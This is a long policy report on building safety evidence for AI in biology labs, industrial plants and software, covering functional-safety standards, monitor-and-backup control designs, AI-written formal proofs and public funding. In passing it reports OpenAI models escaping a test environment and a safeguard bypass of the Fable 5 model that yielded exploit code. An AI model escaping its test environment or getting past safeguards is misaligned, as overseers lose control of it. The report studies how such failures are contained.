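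A laboratory could also test an AI on work that its own staff know how to judge, such as a dozen past projects with the conclusions removed. That would take up some of its best scientists' time, and the results might not be much use to anyone else.

The US government pays for AI Forge, in which university teams do the research with access to leading companies' models and computing power. Drug companies have a strong commercial reason to check AI results before spending money on a clinical trial. Academic researchers have less reason to check them, because they usually get more credit for a new finding than for repeating someone else's.

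### Accidents or misuse first?

GovAI wants more attention paid to accidents and notes that they have a long, well-documented history in both secret weapons programmes and ordinary research. If AI leads more people to run more experiments, accidents may become more common even if each experiment is as safe as before.

GovAI has four main proposals. Users would have to show that they meet biosafety standards before getting managed access to a high-risk biological model. A central registry would collect reports of accidents and near misses involving AI, and could eventually supply the accident rates missing from *Safe-SDL*. Insurers, investors and grant-makers would consider biosafety before backing a project. Self-driving laboratories would get standards for physical containment, including conditions under which an experiment must stop until someone has reviewed it.

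The case for keeping misuse first is that it can do more harm. GovAI itself accepts that misuse is rarer than accidents but often more serious. Suppose there are 1,000 accidents a year that cost £20,000 each, and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that costs £100bn. The accidents cost £20m a year, but the expected cost of the attack is £100m a year. Unlike accidents, misuse also involves people who look for ways round each new safeguard.

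That comparison alone doesn't settle where to spend the next pound. If £1m of neglected safety work prevented a fifth of the accidents, it would save £4m a year. If another £1m spent on the better-funded work against misuse cut the chance of an attack by 1%, it would save £1m. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the answer. But AI companies already pay for tests and filters against misuse, so it is plausible that more cheap improvements remain in accident prevention.

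The severity argument also depends on what is in the laboratory. An escaped virus, unlike a spilled solvent, could do as much harm as a deliberate release. For work with dangerous pathogens, it would make little sense to give accidents lower priority just because they are unintentional.

Many safeguards help prevent both accidents and misuse. Controlling who can handle a dangerous sample makes theft harder and keeps untrained people away from it. A self-driving laboratory that stops when an experiment goes outside its approved list could catch a badly worded goal as well as a malicious request. GovAI still wants separate measures against the worst kinds of misuse, because a skilled attacker with a private laboratory won't report near misses or install a stop button.

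## What is missing for AI in factories, power grids and other plant?

Engineers in refineries and power stations use a discipline called functional safety to limit dangerous failures. It suits valves, sensors and hand-written software, but is much harder to apply to a controller that learned its behaviour from data.

### How functional safety works

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety and covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Engineers first list the hazards, such as a tank overflowing, and estimate how often each would occur and how much harm it would do. They then define safety functions to reduce the risk, such as closing the inlet valve when the level reaches 90%.

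Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and the owner can tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most one in 500 of the times it is needed. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and this one falls in SIL 2. If a function works continuously, its level depends on dangerous failures per hour instead. The last column shows how long one unit would have to run without a dangerous failure to prove the hourly limit by operation alone.

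| Level | Occasional use: may fail at most | Continuous use: dangerous failures | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1 million hours | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,200 years |

Only failures that leave the plant unprotected count. A valve that closes when it shouldn't may cost a day's production, but it fails safely.

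Manufacturers of ordinary equipment use records of how often each component breaks, rather than running the equipment for centuries, and add a second component where one isn't reliable enough. Software doesn't wear out, so its developers have to follow set methods for specifying, reviewing and testing the code, and these become stricter at each higher level. An assessor then examines the evidence.

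### Why learned models fit badly

Those software methods assume that a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. A neural network consists of numbers set by training, and no single number corresponds to a rule such as "close the valve at 90%". The training data largely take the place of a specification, but a well-run plant produces few near-accidents for the model to learn from. Retraining can also change how the model behaves in situations where nobody intended a change.

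The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against that use at the upper three safety integrity levels. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, a proposal for a new standard, acknowledges that existing functional safety standards don't fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt.

Standards bodies have started to fill the gap. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. India adopted it unchanged a few months later. But the report describes risks and methods without setting requirements, so manufacturers can't certify products against it.

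Its planned successor, TS 22440, would set requirements. Engineers would use them alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project from the German standards body DIN. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3: Examples of application*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. Plant engineers may need worked examples most, since the requirements have to apply to many kinds of AI and machinery.

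### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose the only evidence for a controller is its operating record. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the run must be long enough that a controller failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

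Showing that a system meets a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours requires about three million failure-free hours. That is about 342 years for one unit, or 125 days for a thousand units running together. If one dangerous failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that somebody notices every dangerous failure, that the test conditions match those in later use, and that the units fail independently. But a thousand copies of one model share the same flaws, and if they all run only through a mild summer, none of them will reveal a flaw that appears only in frost. After an update, the count has to start again unless there is a good argument that the old evidence is still valid.

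The AI controller at Yokkaichi ran for 35 days (840 hours) in its first trial of direct control. Even if it had no dangerous failures, the trial would show only that the rate of such failures was below about one in 280 hours. Ten years without a dangerous failure would show that the rate was below about one in 29,000 hours. The plant may be much safer than that, especially with its separate safety instruments, but the controller's record can't prove it.

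Carmakers can collect operating hours much faster. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports on a planned standard for self-driving cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a limit of one incident in 10,000 operating hours. A thousand test cars could demonstrate this by each driving for 30 hours without an incident. The limit would have to be divided among the car's AI subsystems. If ten subsystems shared it equally, each would need a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, and proving that would take 300,000 hours.

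An ordinary benchmark provides far less evidence. If a model answers 1,000 control questions without a mistake, and the questions are a random sample of real decisions, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%. A controller that makes one decision a minute could still make an error every five and a half hours. Most errors might be harmless, but showing that dangerous ones happen less than once in a million hours would take about 180 million test decisions.

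Benchmark questions are rarely a random sample, because someone chooses them. They also tend to be independent of each other, whereas each decision in a plant affects the next. A controller that opens a valve slightly too far may correct itself a minute later, or may make the same mistake until the vessel is empty. The Beijing benchmark of dangerous robot instructions tests whether a model obeys a bad command, but not whether it can keep a process steady when nobody has given one.

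There is little public evidence from real plants. The evidence for the best-known success at Yokkaichi comes from companies involved in the project, and CISA illustrates its guidance with a fictional generator instead of accident records. To estimate a failure rate, an engineer would need to know how many dangerous failures learned controllers have had and how many hours they have run.

### A simpler controller in reserve

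The usual solution, described earlier, is a monitor that can switch control from the AI to a simpler backup, so that safety doesn't depend on the AI. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture.

Suppose the AI creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to deal with one in 1,000 of those situations. An accident should then happen about once in a million hours. Both rates are practical to test. The AI must run for 3,000 hours without creating a dangerous situation, which takes one unit 125 days, and the monitor and backup must handle 3,000 deliberate faults without a miss. Each test gives 95% confidence in its result, so confidence in both together is at least 90%.

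Multiplying the two rates only works if the protection is no more likely to fail when the AI fails than at other times. If both rely on the same sensor and it sticks, both can fail. Even separate devices can fail at the same time. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank's level gauge stuck, the independent high-level switch didn't work either, and the petrol that overflowed caused a huge explosion.

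The backup also needs enough time and power to recover from whatever state the AI has left the plant in. In some plants, stopping is dangerous. Disconnecting a power station during a shortage may protect its turbine but could black out a city. If the monitor switches to the backup too readily, the owner loses most of the benefit of using AI.

### A worked case: liquid in a vessel

A certificate can prove that the backup will bring the process under control. Consider a vessel whose liquid must stay within 10 percentage points of its target level. Let x be the number of points above target, and y the extra inflow in points per minute. Each minute, the backup removes half of the level error and the extra inflow halves by itself:

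next x = x/2 + y

next y = y/2

These are invented numbers, and a real vessel would need more variables. If the level starts on target with an extra inflow of 4, the level error over the next few minutes is 0, 4, 4, 3, 2. The error rises before it falls, so watching the error alone doesn't prove that the vessel will settle. The sum x² + y² doesn't work either, because it rises from 16 to 20 in the first minute. But another combination does work:

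V = x² + 4y²

In this example V goes 64, 32, 20, 10, 4.25. To prove that it always falls, an engineer can calculate the drop from any starting point:

V − next V = x²/2 + (x/2 − y)² + y²

Squares can't be negative, so V falls every minute until the vessel is exactly on target. This makes V a Lyapunov function, the kind of certificate described earlier.

Anyone who knows school algebra can check the proof in a few lines. Finding a formula that works is harder. In this example, trying a few numbers in place of the 4 would be enough, but guessing won't work for a power grid with hundreds of variables and a neural network in control. Ammann wants AI to search for the formula and a small, trusted program to check it. If the AI proposes a bad formula, the checker rejects it, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't make the plant less safe.

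The certificate also shows when the backup has to take over. The level error can never exceed the square root of V, and V only falls while the backup is in control. So if the backup takes over while V is at most 100, the level will stay within 10 points of target.

Suppose the AI could raise the level by at most 2 points in a minute, on top of the rise from the extra inflow. If the level is 5 points too high and the extra inflow is 2, the level could be at most 9 points too high a minute later. V would then be 97, so the AI can continue. If the level is 6 points too high, V could reach 116, so the monitor hands over to the backup at once. V is only 52 at that moment, so the backup will keep the error below about 7.2 points.

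The engineer's proof needs only a limit on how much the AI can do in one minute, which a slow valve can enforce physically. The engineer doesn't have to prove anything about how the AI makes decisions.

### What governments advise

The guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 broadly supports this arrangement. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because they can make up information. It advises owners to set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation or manual control, and to update their existing safety procedures to cover the ways the AI can fail. It also advises them to test a new system away from the live plant first, preferably with real control hardware before the final stage.

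CISA also advises owners to keep a person involved when AI controls equipment. That works well when the AI recommends a repair for next week, but is much weaker protection when the AI moves valves. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A fast process therefore needs an automatic backup.

According to the advice, owners' contracts should require suppliers to disclose where a product contains AI, report signs that it could act improperly, and let the operator switch it off. Owners should also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without letting the AI system connect back in, so that an attacker who takes over the AI doesn't automatically get a route to the machinery.

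CISA's guidance is voluntary and sets no limits on failure rates. In its generator example, success means 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but false alarms should be "rare", with no figure given. CISA acknowledges that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and the technical standards it lists are about cyber security. Owners who follow the guidance will know they need thorough tests but will still have to design them.

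### Proof is getting cheaper

Formal verification could supply some of the missing evidence, but it has traditionally been too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). But Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

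Some proofs now take much less work because of AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

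The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed software many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements about every possible input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote proofs that the compiled programs would finish normally, and a proof checker called Rocq checked them. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

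Comparing this with seL4 exaggerates the fall in cost. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says, while most of the library proofs show only that particular test programs won't crash, so a library could pass and still return the wrong answer. The work took a few weeks of elapsed time, but many copies of Claude could have been running at once, which would add to the computing bill. Still, no team could have written 180 million lines of proof by hand in that time, so the work did save expert labour.

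Proof writing suits AI because mistakes are easy to catch. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. But a person has to read and judge a safety report written in ordinary English.

The Anthropic proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple family of chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a family that is much more widely used and harder to model. AI models and human experts worked on it together. Both projects verified the compiled program, so their proofs don't rely on the compiler having translated the source code correctly. Verifying compiled programs could help plants, whose suppliers may be unwilling to share source code.

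Lower costs won't remove every obstacle to formal verification. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the blogger astrangeattractor warns that old programming languages may lack the necessary tools and that people may not adopt verified code once it exists. Both problems are probably worse in industry. A plant may run equipment for decades, and its owner will hesitate to replace working software if that means a shutdown and a new safety approval.

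### Is the model of the plant right?

Even a valid proof applies to the real plant only if the model of the plant is accurate. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to writing specifications and models. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the vessel example supports their argument.

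Suppose the vessel's outlet becomes completely blocked when the level is 5 points too high and the extra inflow is 4. V is 89, well within the certified range. But the backup can no longer remove any liquid, so the level error goes 5, 9, 11, 12 and passes the limit in the second minute. The algebra is still correct, but it assumes a working outlet.

Engineers can make a proof less fragile by having it cover a range of conditions. The same formula for V still works if a partial blockage reduces the share of the level error that the backup removes each minute from half to a fifth. The engineers then have to show that blockages never get worse than that, which requires measurements and maintenance records, not a faster proof checker.

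A monitor can also compare the plant with its model while both are running, as Ammann proposes. With the outlet blocked, the model predicts an error of 6.5 points after one minute, but the sensor shows 9. The monitor could raise the alarm then, before the level reaches its limit. The backup still couldn't drain the vessel, so the plant would need a separate way to shut off the inflow.

The scarce tools for plants are realistic models with known margins of error, and collections of faults for testing monitors and backups. Software is easier to model because chip makers publish exactly what each instruction does, while nobody publishes an equally exact description of a corroding pipe. This may be one reason to begin with software, as Ammann's British programme now does. It puts cybersecurity first and lists industrial process control among its possible later uses.

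### Who would build these tools?

AI companies are well placed to build tools for writing and checking proofs, and Anthropic's library work shows that at least one will do some of this voluntarily. They are less likely to model individual plants, because each model would have few buyers and plant operators keep the necessary data private.

Most operators can't afford their own team of AI and verification specialists. Equipment makers such as Yokogawa are better candidates to supply the monitor and backup. They know the hardware, can build the same protection into many products, and may see how it performs at several customers' plants. An operator who buys from them still has to supply details that only the plant's staff know, such as how often an outlet blocks.

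Insurers have records of accidents at many plants and could use them to decide which faults to test. But those records may contain little about a new kind of controller until it has been in use for years. Certifiers have engineers who already assess safety equipment, but they need agreed requirements to assess it against, and those for AI aren't finished. Certifiers could also work on Ammann's question of how an outsider can tell that a proof refers to the system actually installed.

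It is not clear who would collect operating hours and failures from competing manufacturers. A thousand units running continuously could log three million hours in 125 days, but those hours can be combined as evidence only if the units are similar enough to compare and their owners report every dangerous failure. Manufacturers might not want to share good records that give them an advantage, and they have even less reason to share bad ones.

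## Should public money pay for the missing tools?

Governments could pay for the protein-model tests, laboratory trials and pooled failure records that no single company has much reason to fund. Several American groups want them to. Most of these groups' arguments are about AI safety research in general, so the arguments support some of these tools much better than others.

### The case that advocates make

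ARI wants Congress to fund "assurance science", research into how to measure and limit the risks of AI systems. It says this research is scarce because companies put competition first and the work is very hard. An engineer can find and correct the faulty line in ordinary software, but there was no such line to correct when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July. Researchers can still explain only part of what happens inside a model, and nobody has a defence that reliably withstands attack.

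A law making every company spend more could address the competition problem, but it couldn't guarantee the discoveries needed to build these tools. ARI adds that philanthropists have tried to fill the gap with too little money, whereas the federal government has paid for large shared projects before, such as the Human Genome Project.

In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon matches the type of funding to how developed a tool is. Small, fast grants suit early ideas. For a tool with a clear target, the government could set up a dedicated research team or promise to buy the finished product. He thinks agencies could start by redirecting 5–10% of their existing AI research money. He estimates that a fellowship for young researchers, including the grants they would hand out, would cost about $40m a year.

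Both proposals are mainly about the leading general-purpose models, whose makers can best afford to pay. The same reasoning is stronger for a free protein model from a university, but neither proposal applies it to such models.

### Is AI safety a global public good?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Chinese universities and elsewhere, extends the argument about free-riding from companies to countries. A government that develops a safety method pays the whole cost, while other governments can use it for free, so each may wait for another to go first. A country would not need to wait if it gained enough from a tool to justify paying for it whatever the others did.

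The paper also separates problems that one country can solve from those that need many. A better method of formal verification has to be found only once, so a single government could pay for it on everyone's behalf. Other protection is limited by the country with the weakest safeguards. If one country lets companies sell dangerous DNA to anyone, better screening in Britain does little to stop a buyer who orders from abroad.

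The researchers have several doubts about the label. If safety becomes everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may feel less pressure to deal with it. Companies may also do less safety research if others expect them to pay for it and then give away the results. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as one more barrier to developing their own AI.

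The label fits some tools badly even apart from companies' ability to keep them private. Making a model more reliable usually makes it a better product too, so a company could describe ordinary product development as safety work and ask for a grant. According to the paper, test procedures, monitors and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from such improvements. Most of the missing tools for science and industry are of this kind, although a developer can also use a good test of protein models to build a more capable model.

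The paper recommends no particular policy, and its co-authors don't all agree with every point. It supports looking for tools that markets neglect, but it doesn't show that any given tool deserves public money.

### The Fable episode

SecureBio argues that the government needs better ways to judge dangerous models, citing the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 as its main example. The Commerce Department sent its order by letter on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. The order covered foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employs. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality quickly. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement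 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Cybersecurity Dive reports that leading cybersecurity experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

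Officials had some reason to worry. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had thought the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so an easy way to bypass them could have been a serious threat.

SecureBio concludes that officials improvised because they had so little to help them decide calmly. It expects the problem to be worse in biology, because there is no clear line at which a model's help becomes dangerous. But the government had people who could test the model. American and British officials had examined Fable's safeguards before its release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how they had also tested earlier versions of the company's classifiers under standing agreements. During the dispute, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Fable's old and new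 safeguards. Officials had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was and no settled procedure for acting on that judgement.

Companies may supply part of this themselves. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low for added ability, because weaker models could do the same thing.

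However, the companies would be writing the scale used to judge their own products. A similar scale for biology would also need laboratory evidence of how much a model helps an attacker, which is slow and expensive to collect. The Fable dispute therefore supports a clear legal process more than a large research budget. SecureBio itself asks mainly for rules, standards and incentives.

### Would it replace private money?

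Public funding has high additionality if it produces something that nobody would have built without it. Take the earlier tool that cost £6m and brought benefits of £35m. If there is a 50% chance that a company would have built it anyway, a grant brings an expected extra benefit of £17.5m. If the chance is 90%, the extra benefit is only £3.5m, and a funder with a fixed budget should spend the £6m on something else. In general, the grant is worth making if

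(1 − q)B > C

where q is the chance that somebody would have built the tool anyway, B is its benefit and C is its cost. Here q has to be below about 83%.

In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. A grant for that work would probably have replaced the company's own money.

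The best evidence that public research money can add to private work comes from medicine. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and patents by drug and biotechnology firms. It couldn't simply compare well-funded research areas with poorly funded ones, because the NIH may put more money into areas that were about to produce patents anyway.

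They got round this by using the luck involved in winning a grant. The NIH ranks applications by score and funds them in order until the money runs out, so projects just above and below the cut-off are nearly equally good. A research area with ten applications close to the cut-off would win about five grants on average. If it wins seven, the extra two are a windfall, worth about $3.2m at the average grant size. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether areas with larger windfalls led to more company patents later. They counted patents on related subjects even if these didn't cite NIH research, so that any private work the grants had displaced would lower the total.

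An extra $10m of NIH money led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. If public money had fully replaced private work, the figure would have been zero. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about zero to 5.3. A simpler comparison that didn't rely on windfalls gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, but it is less able to rule out the possibility that the NIH picked promising areas.

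ARI says the NIH raised the number of patents without crowding out private investment. That goes a little further than the main result from Azoulay and colleagues, which counts patents and not company spending. They acknowledge that firms could have spent less and still patented more, for instance by hiring researchers the NIH had trained.

The result only partly applies to safety tools. Most NIH money goes to basic research, and a drug firm that builds on that research can patent a medicine and sell it for years. A company that builds on a published test for dangerous protein models may have nothing new to sell. Public money may therefore attract less private work here than it does in medicine. But companies spend so little on testing free protein models that there is hardly any private money to replace.

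The study also found that over half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. Safety research could spread in a similar way, since a method for checking a protein model's predictions in the laboratory would also work on a chatbot's. A funder who reviewed only the effects on protein models would then miss some of the benefit.

### Would it subsidise rich companies?

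The publicly funded American and British institutes examined Anthropic's classifiers and found weaknesses, which the company then fixed. A taxpayer could fairly ask why Anthropic shouldn't pay for work that improved its product.

The usual argument for public funding is that it gives the public an independent opinion, which a company can't produce about itself. That justifies paying for evaluation, but not for fixing the problems it finds. Under the research consortium that Kraprayoon proposes, companies would lend their models and computing power, and in return government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face in selling AI. Companies would keep full commercial rights to the results, while the government could use them for its own purposes. A university that needed one of the resulting tools might still have to buy it, even though taxpayers had helped pay for it. A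 funder could avoid this by requiring that the tools be published, with restricted access to dangerous material such as questions that test whether a model can help build weapons.

### Should whoever creates the risk pay?

A company that sells a risky product should arguably pay to test it, through liability or regulation. This is a good argument against using public money for a rich company's routine tests. It is weaker when there is no seller to charge, as when a university group gives its model away.

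A rule also needs a test. Parliament could require every protein model to pass a safety test, but nobody has worked out which scores mean danger. Public money could pay to develop the test, and companies could then pay each time they used it. This would cost taxpayers much less than funding both its development and its use.

### Are public agencies up to it?

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, warns that new government bodies are politically fragile. His main example is the US AI Safety Institute, which had only $10m and which he says the government "dismantled and repurposed" within eighteen months. In June 2025 it became CAISI, and the Commerce Secretary described its earlier mission as censorship. Britain's AI Safety Institute had £100m and strong technical staff, but the government also renamed it, to the AI Security Institute,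 which Wallsten sees as a narrowing of its work.

"Dismantled" is too strong, since CAISI was still able to test Fable's safeguards a year later. Since the British institute changed its name, its researchers have also worked on Fable and on the data-filtering study of protein models. But CAISI's position has worsened since Wallsten wrote. A June 2026 executive order divided the testing of new models among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the main role, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

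By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The end of publication may matter most for the case for public funding, because universities and small companies can't learn from test results that the centre keeps secret, even though the government can still use them.

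Congress could give the centre a more secure future. A House committee approved a bill in June to establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to provide the money each year, and a president could still appoint a director who publishes nothing.

Too much security also has risks. Wallsten notes that agencies that last long enough develop interests of their own and become almost impossible to reform or close. He would prefer an independent research institute with about fourteen scholars, a budget of $12m a year and an endowment that its donors could never take back. The endowment would need to be $300m at the start if the institute spent 4% of it each year. The institute would study how companies and governments behave, and it wouldn't need access to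 AI models. An endowment would give less protection to a body that tests models, because companies could still refuse it access.

A simpler protection is to give grants to several outside groups and require them to publish. If the agency then closes, the methods they published remain available. This works for a mathematical proof or a set of laboratory measurements, but less well for a chatbot test that needs new questions and repeated runs.

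AI companies now replace their models within months, and a public grant can take longer than that to arrive. Kraprayoon proposes that agencies recruit researchers for fixed terms to award small grants quickly, which existing law allows. Fast grants suit a new test or a short experiment, but they can't pay for years of failure records.

### Will AI make the tools cheap enough anyway?

AI has already cut the work involved in some software proofs. If it also makes other tools cheaper to build, companies may build them without public money. In the earlier example, each of the five firms would gain £1m from the £6m tool, so if AI brought the cost below £1m, any one of them would gain by building it alone.

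But AI doesn't make every part of a tool cheaper. Suppose £2m of the £6m pays for laboratory work that takes as much time and equipment as before. Even if everything else became free, no firm would build the tool alone. The five firms could still build it together, so they would need an agreement more than a subsidy. Somebody also has to check the tools that AI builds.

A funder could reasonably wait a year to buy proofs, because they are getting cheaper. It makes less sense to wait to fund laboratory trials, plant measurements and records of failures, which take time however good the software gets.

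### Three questions for a funder

Someone deciding whether to fund a particular tool could ask:

1. Would anybody build it anyway?
2. Do its benefits go mainly to people whom nobody can charge?
3. Could a rule make the people who benefit, or whoever creates the risk, pay instead?

Public money is easiest to justify when the answers are no, yes and no. The table applies the questions to three tools.

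| | Refusal test for a commercial chatbot | Danger test for an open-weight university protein model | Safety evidence for one company's plant controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built anyway? | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Benefits go to people nobody can charge? | Partly | Yes | Only a little |
| Could a rule make someone pay? | Yes, the developer | Not easily | Yes, the plant's owner or supplier |
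| Best use of public money | Independent checks | Most of the cost | Only parts that many plants can share |

Several leading chatbot companies already license refusal or capability tests from SecureBio. The public benefits if a test shows that a model helps attackers, but a law could fairly easily make the developer pay for the test. Public money is more useful for checking the companies' results and for testing models whose makers won't cooperate. For instance, a Chinese company that gives its model away may have no reason to pay an American tester, and an American law may not apply to it.

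The protein model is different because the university has nothing to sell. Epoch AI's count showed that developers of such models rarely test them for dangerous abilities. A rule could require the university to test its model, but the university would probably pay for the test from a research grant. Such grants often come from the government, so the public would often still be paying. The test also has to come before release, because the university can't take back a model that people have downloaded. It would be sensible to fund a small experiment first to find out whether the model can do anything dangerous.

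A plant's owner has good reason to pay for evidence that its controller is safe, since a failure could wreck the equipment. The neighbours benefit too, but they don't need to pay, because a regulator can refuse to let the plant run until the owner produces the evidence. A public grant would mostly save the owner money. But a shared collection of sensor faults or a register of failures at many plants might need public money to get started, even if every plant can easily pay for its own tests, because owners could use either one without helping to pay for it.

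The hardest question to answer is whether anybody would build the tool without public money, partly because a company that wants a grant has an incentive to say no. A funder can check by asking the firms that would benefit to contribute, as with the pooled £5m in the earlier example. If they offer nothing, the tool may be worth less to them than the funder thought, or they may be hoping that taxpayers will pay for all of it.

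## What have governments funded so far?

Britain and the United States have started to pay for safety tools, but few that a biologist or a plant operator would use directly. Most of the money for safety goes to secure software, defences against outbreaks and general research on how AI models behave. Much larger sums go to AI for making discoveries, which creates more systems to test.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

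The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds unusually risky research, is spending £59m on Safeguarded AI, which Ammann directs. The programme started in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027.

In ARIA's original plan, a "gatekeeper" would let an AI system control something important only after checking a proof that it was safe. ARIA named energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare as fields where teams could test this. Mathematicians would develop the theory and programmers would turn it into tools. One non-profit would get £18m to train AI to use the tools, and industrial teams would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials.

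The theory money went to 22 teams, mostly at British universities, though a few researchers are independent. Ammann's programme expects them to produce a single document, about as long as a dissertation, that defines languages for describing a plant, stating what it must never do and recording the proof. One team, at Birmingham, works on certificates for systems that involve chance, where the key quantity has to fall on average instead of at every step.

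In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18m competition shortly before applications closed. It had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen no winner. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for.

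ARIA no longer expected its £18m to produce much that companies wouldn't build anyway, which means q in the earlier formula had risen. It therefore moved the money, about 30% of the programme's budget, into open-source tools. The decision looks good so far for software, because within a year Anthropic and Theorem had used a commercial model to write proofs for 123 libraries. There is no similar evidence yet that commercial models can produce an accurate description of a working plant.

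The programme also changed its aims. According to Ammann's May 2026 thesis, an international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now tries to make society harder to damage, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple favoured a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over their own wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall could keep an intruder away from a valve controller, but it would not prevent a bad decision by the controller itself.

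### What the change meant for industrial teams

ARIA turned the industrial part of the programme into a broader applications area that also accepts purely digital projects. The current call covers only cybersecurity. Universities, companies and non-profits can apply to build software components with computer-checked proofs. Those selected work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each finished system.

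The industrial teams lost the AI system that the £18m was meant to fund. They can presumably combine the open-source tools with a commercial model, but they would have to do more of the integration themselves.

New industrial teams may have to wait for funding, perhaps for too long. Ammann's thesis still lists industrial process control, waterworks, and vaccine and drug supply chains as possible uses. In May 2026 the programme had some applications money left, but Ammann hadn't decided whether to hold another call in 2027. A team that won a grant in mid-2027 would have about six months before the programme ended, and the field test at Yokkaichi alone took almost a year.

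The programme also looks for uses that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A national power grid might qualify, but a single distillation column would not. This is a sensible way to get a large return from a small number of projects, but it leaves out tools with few buyers, which companies are also likely to neglect.

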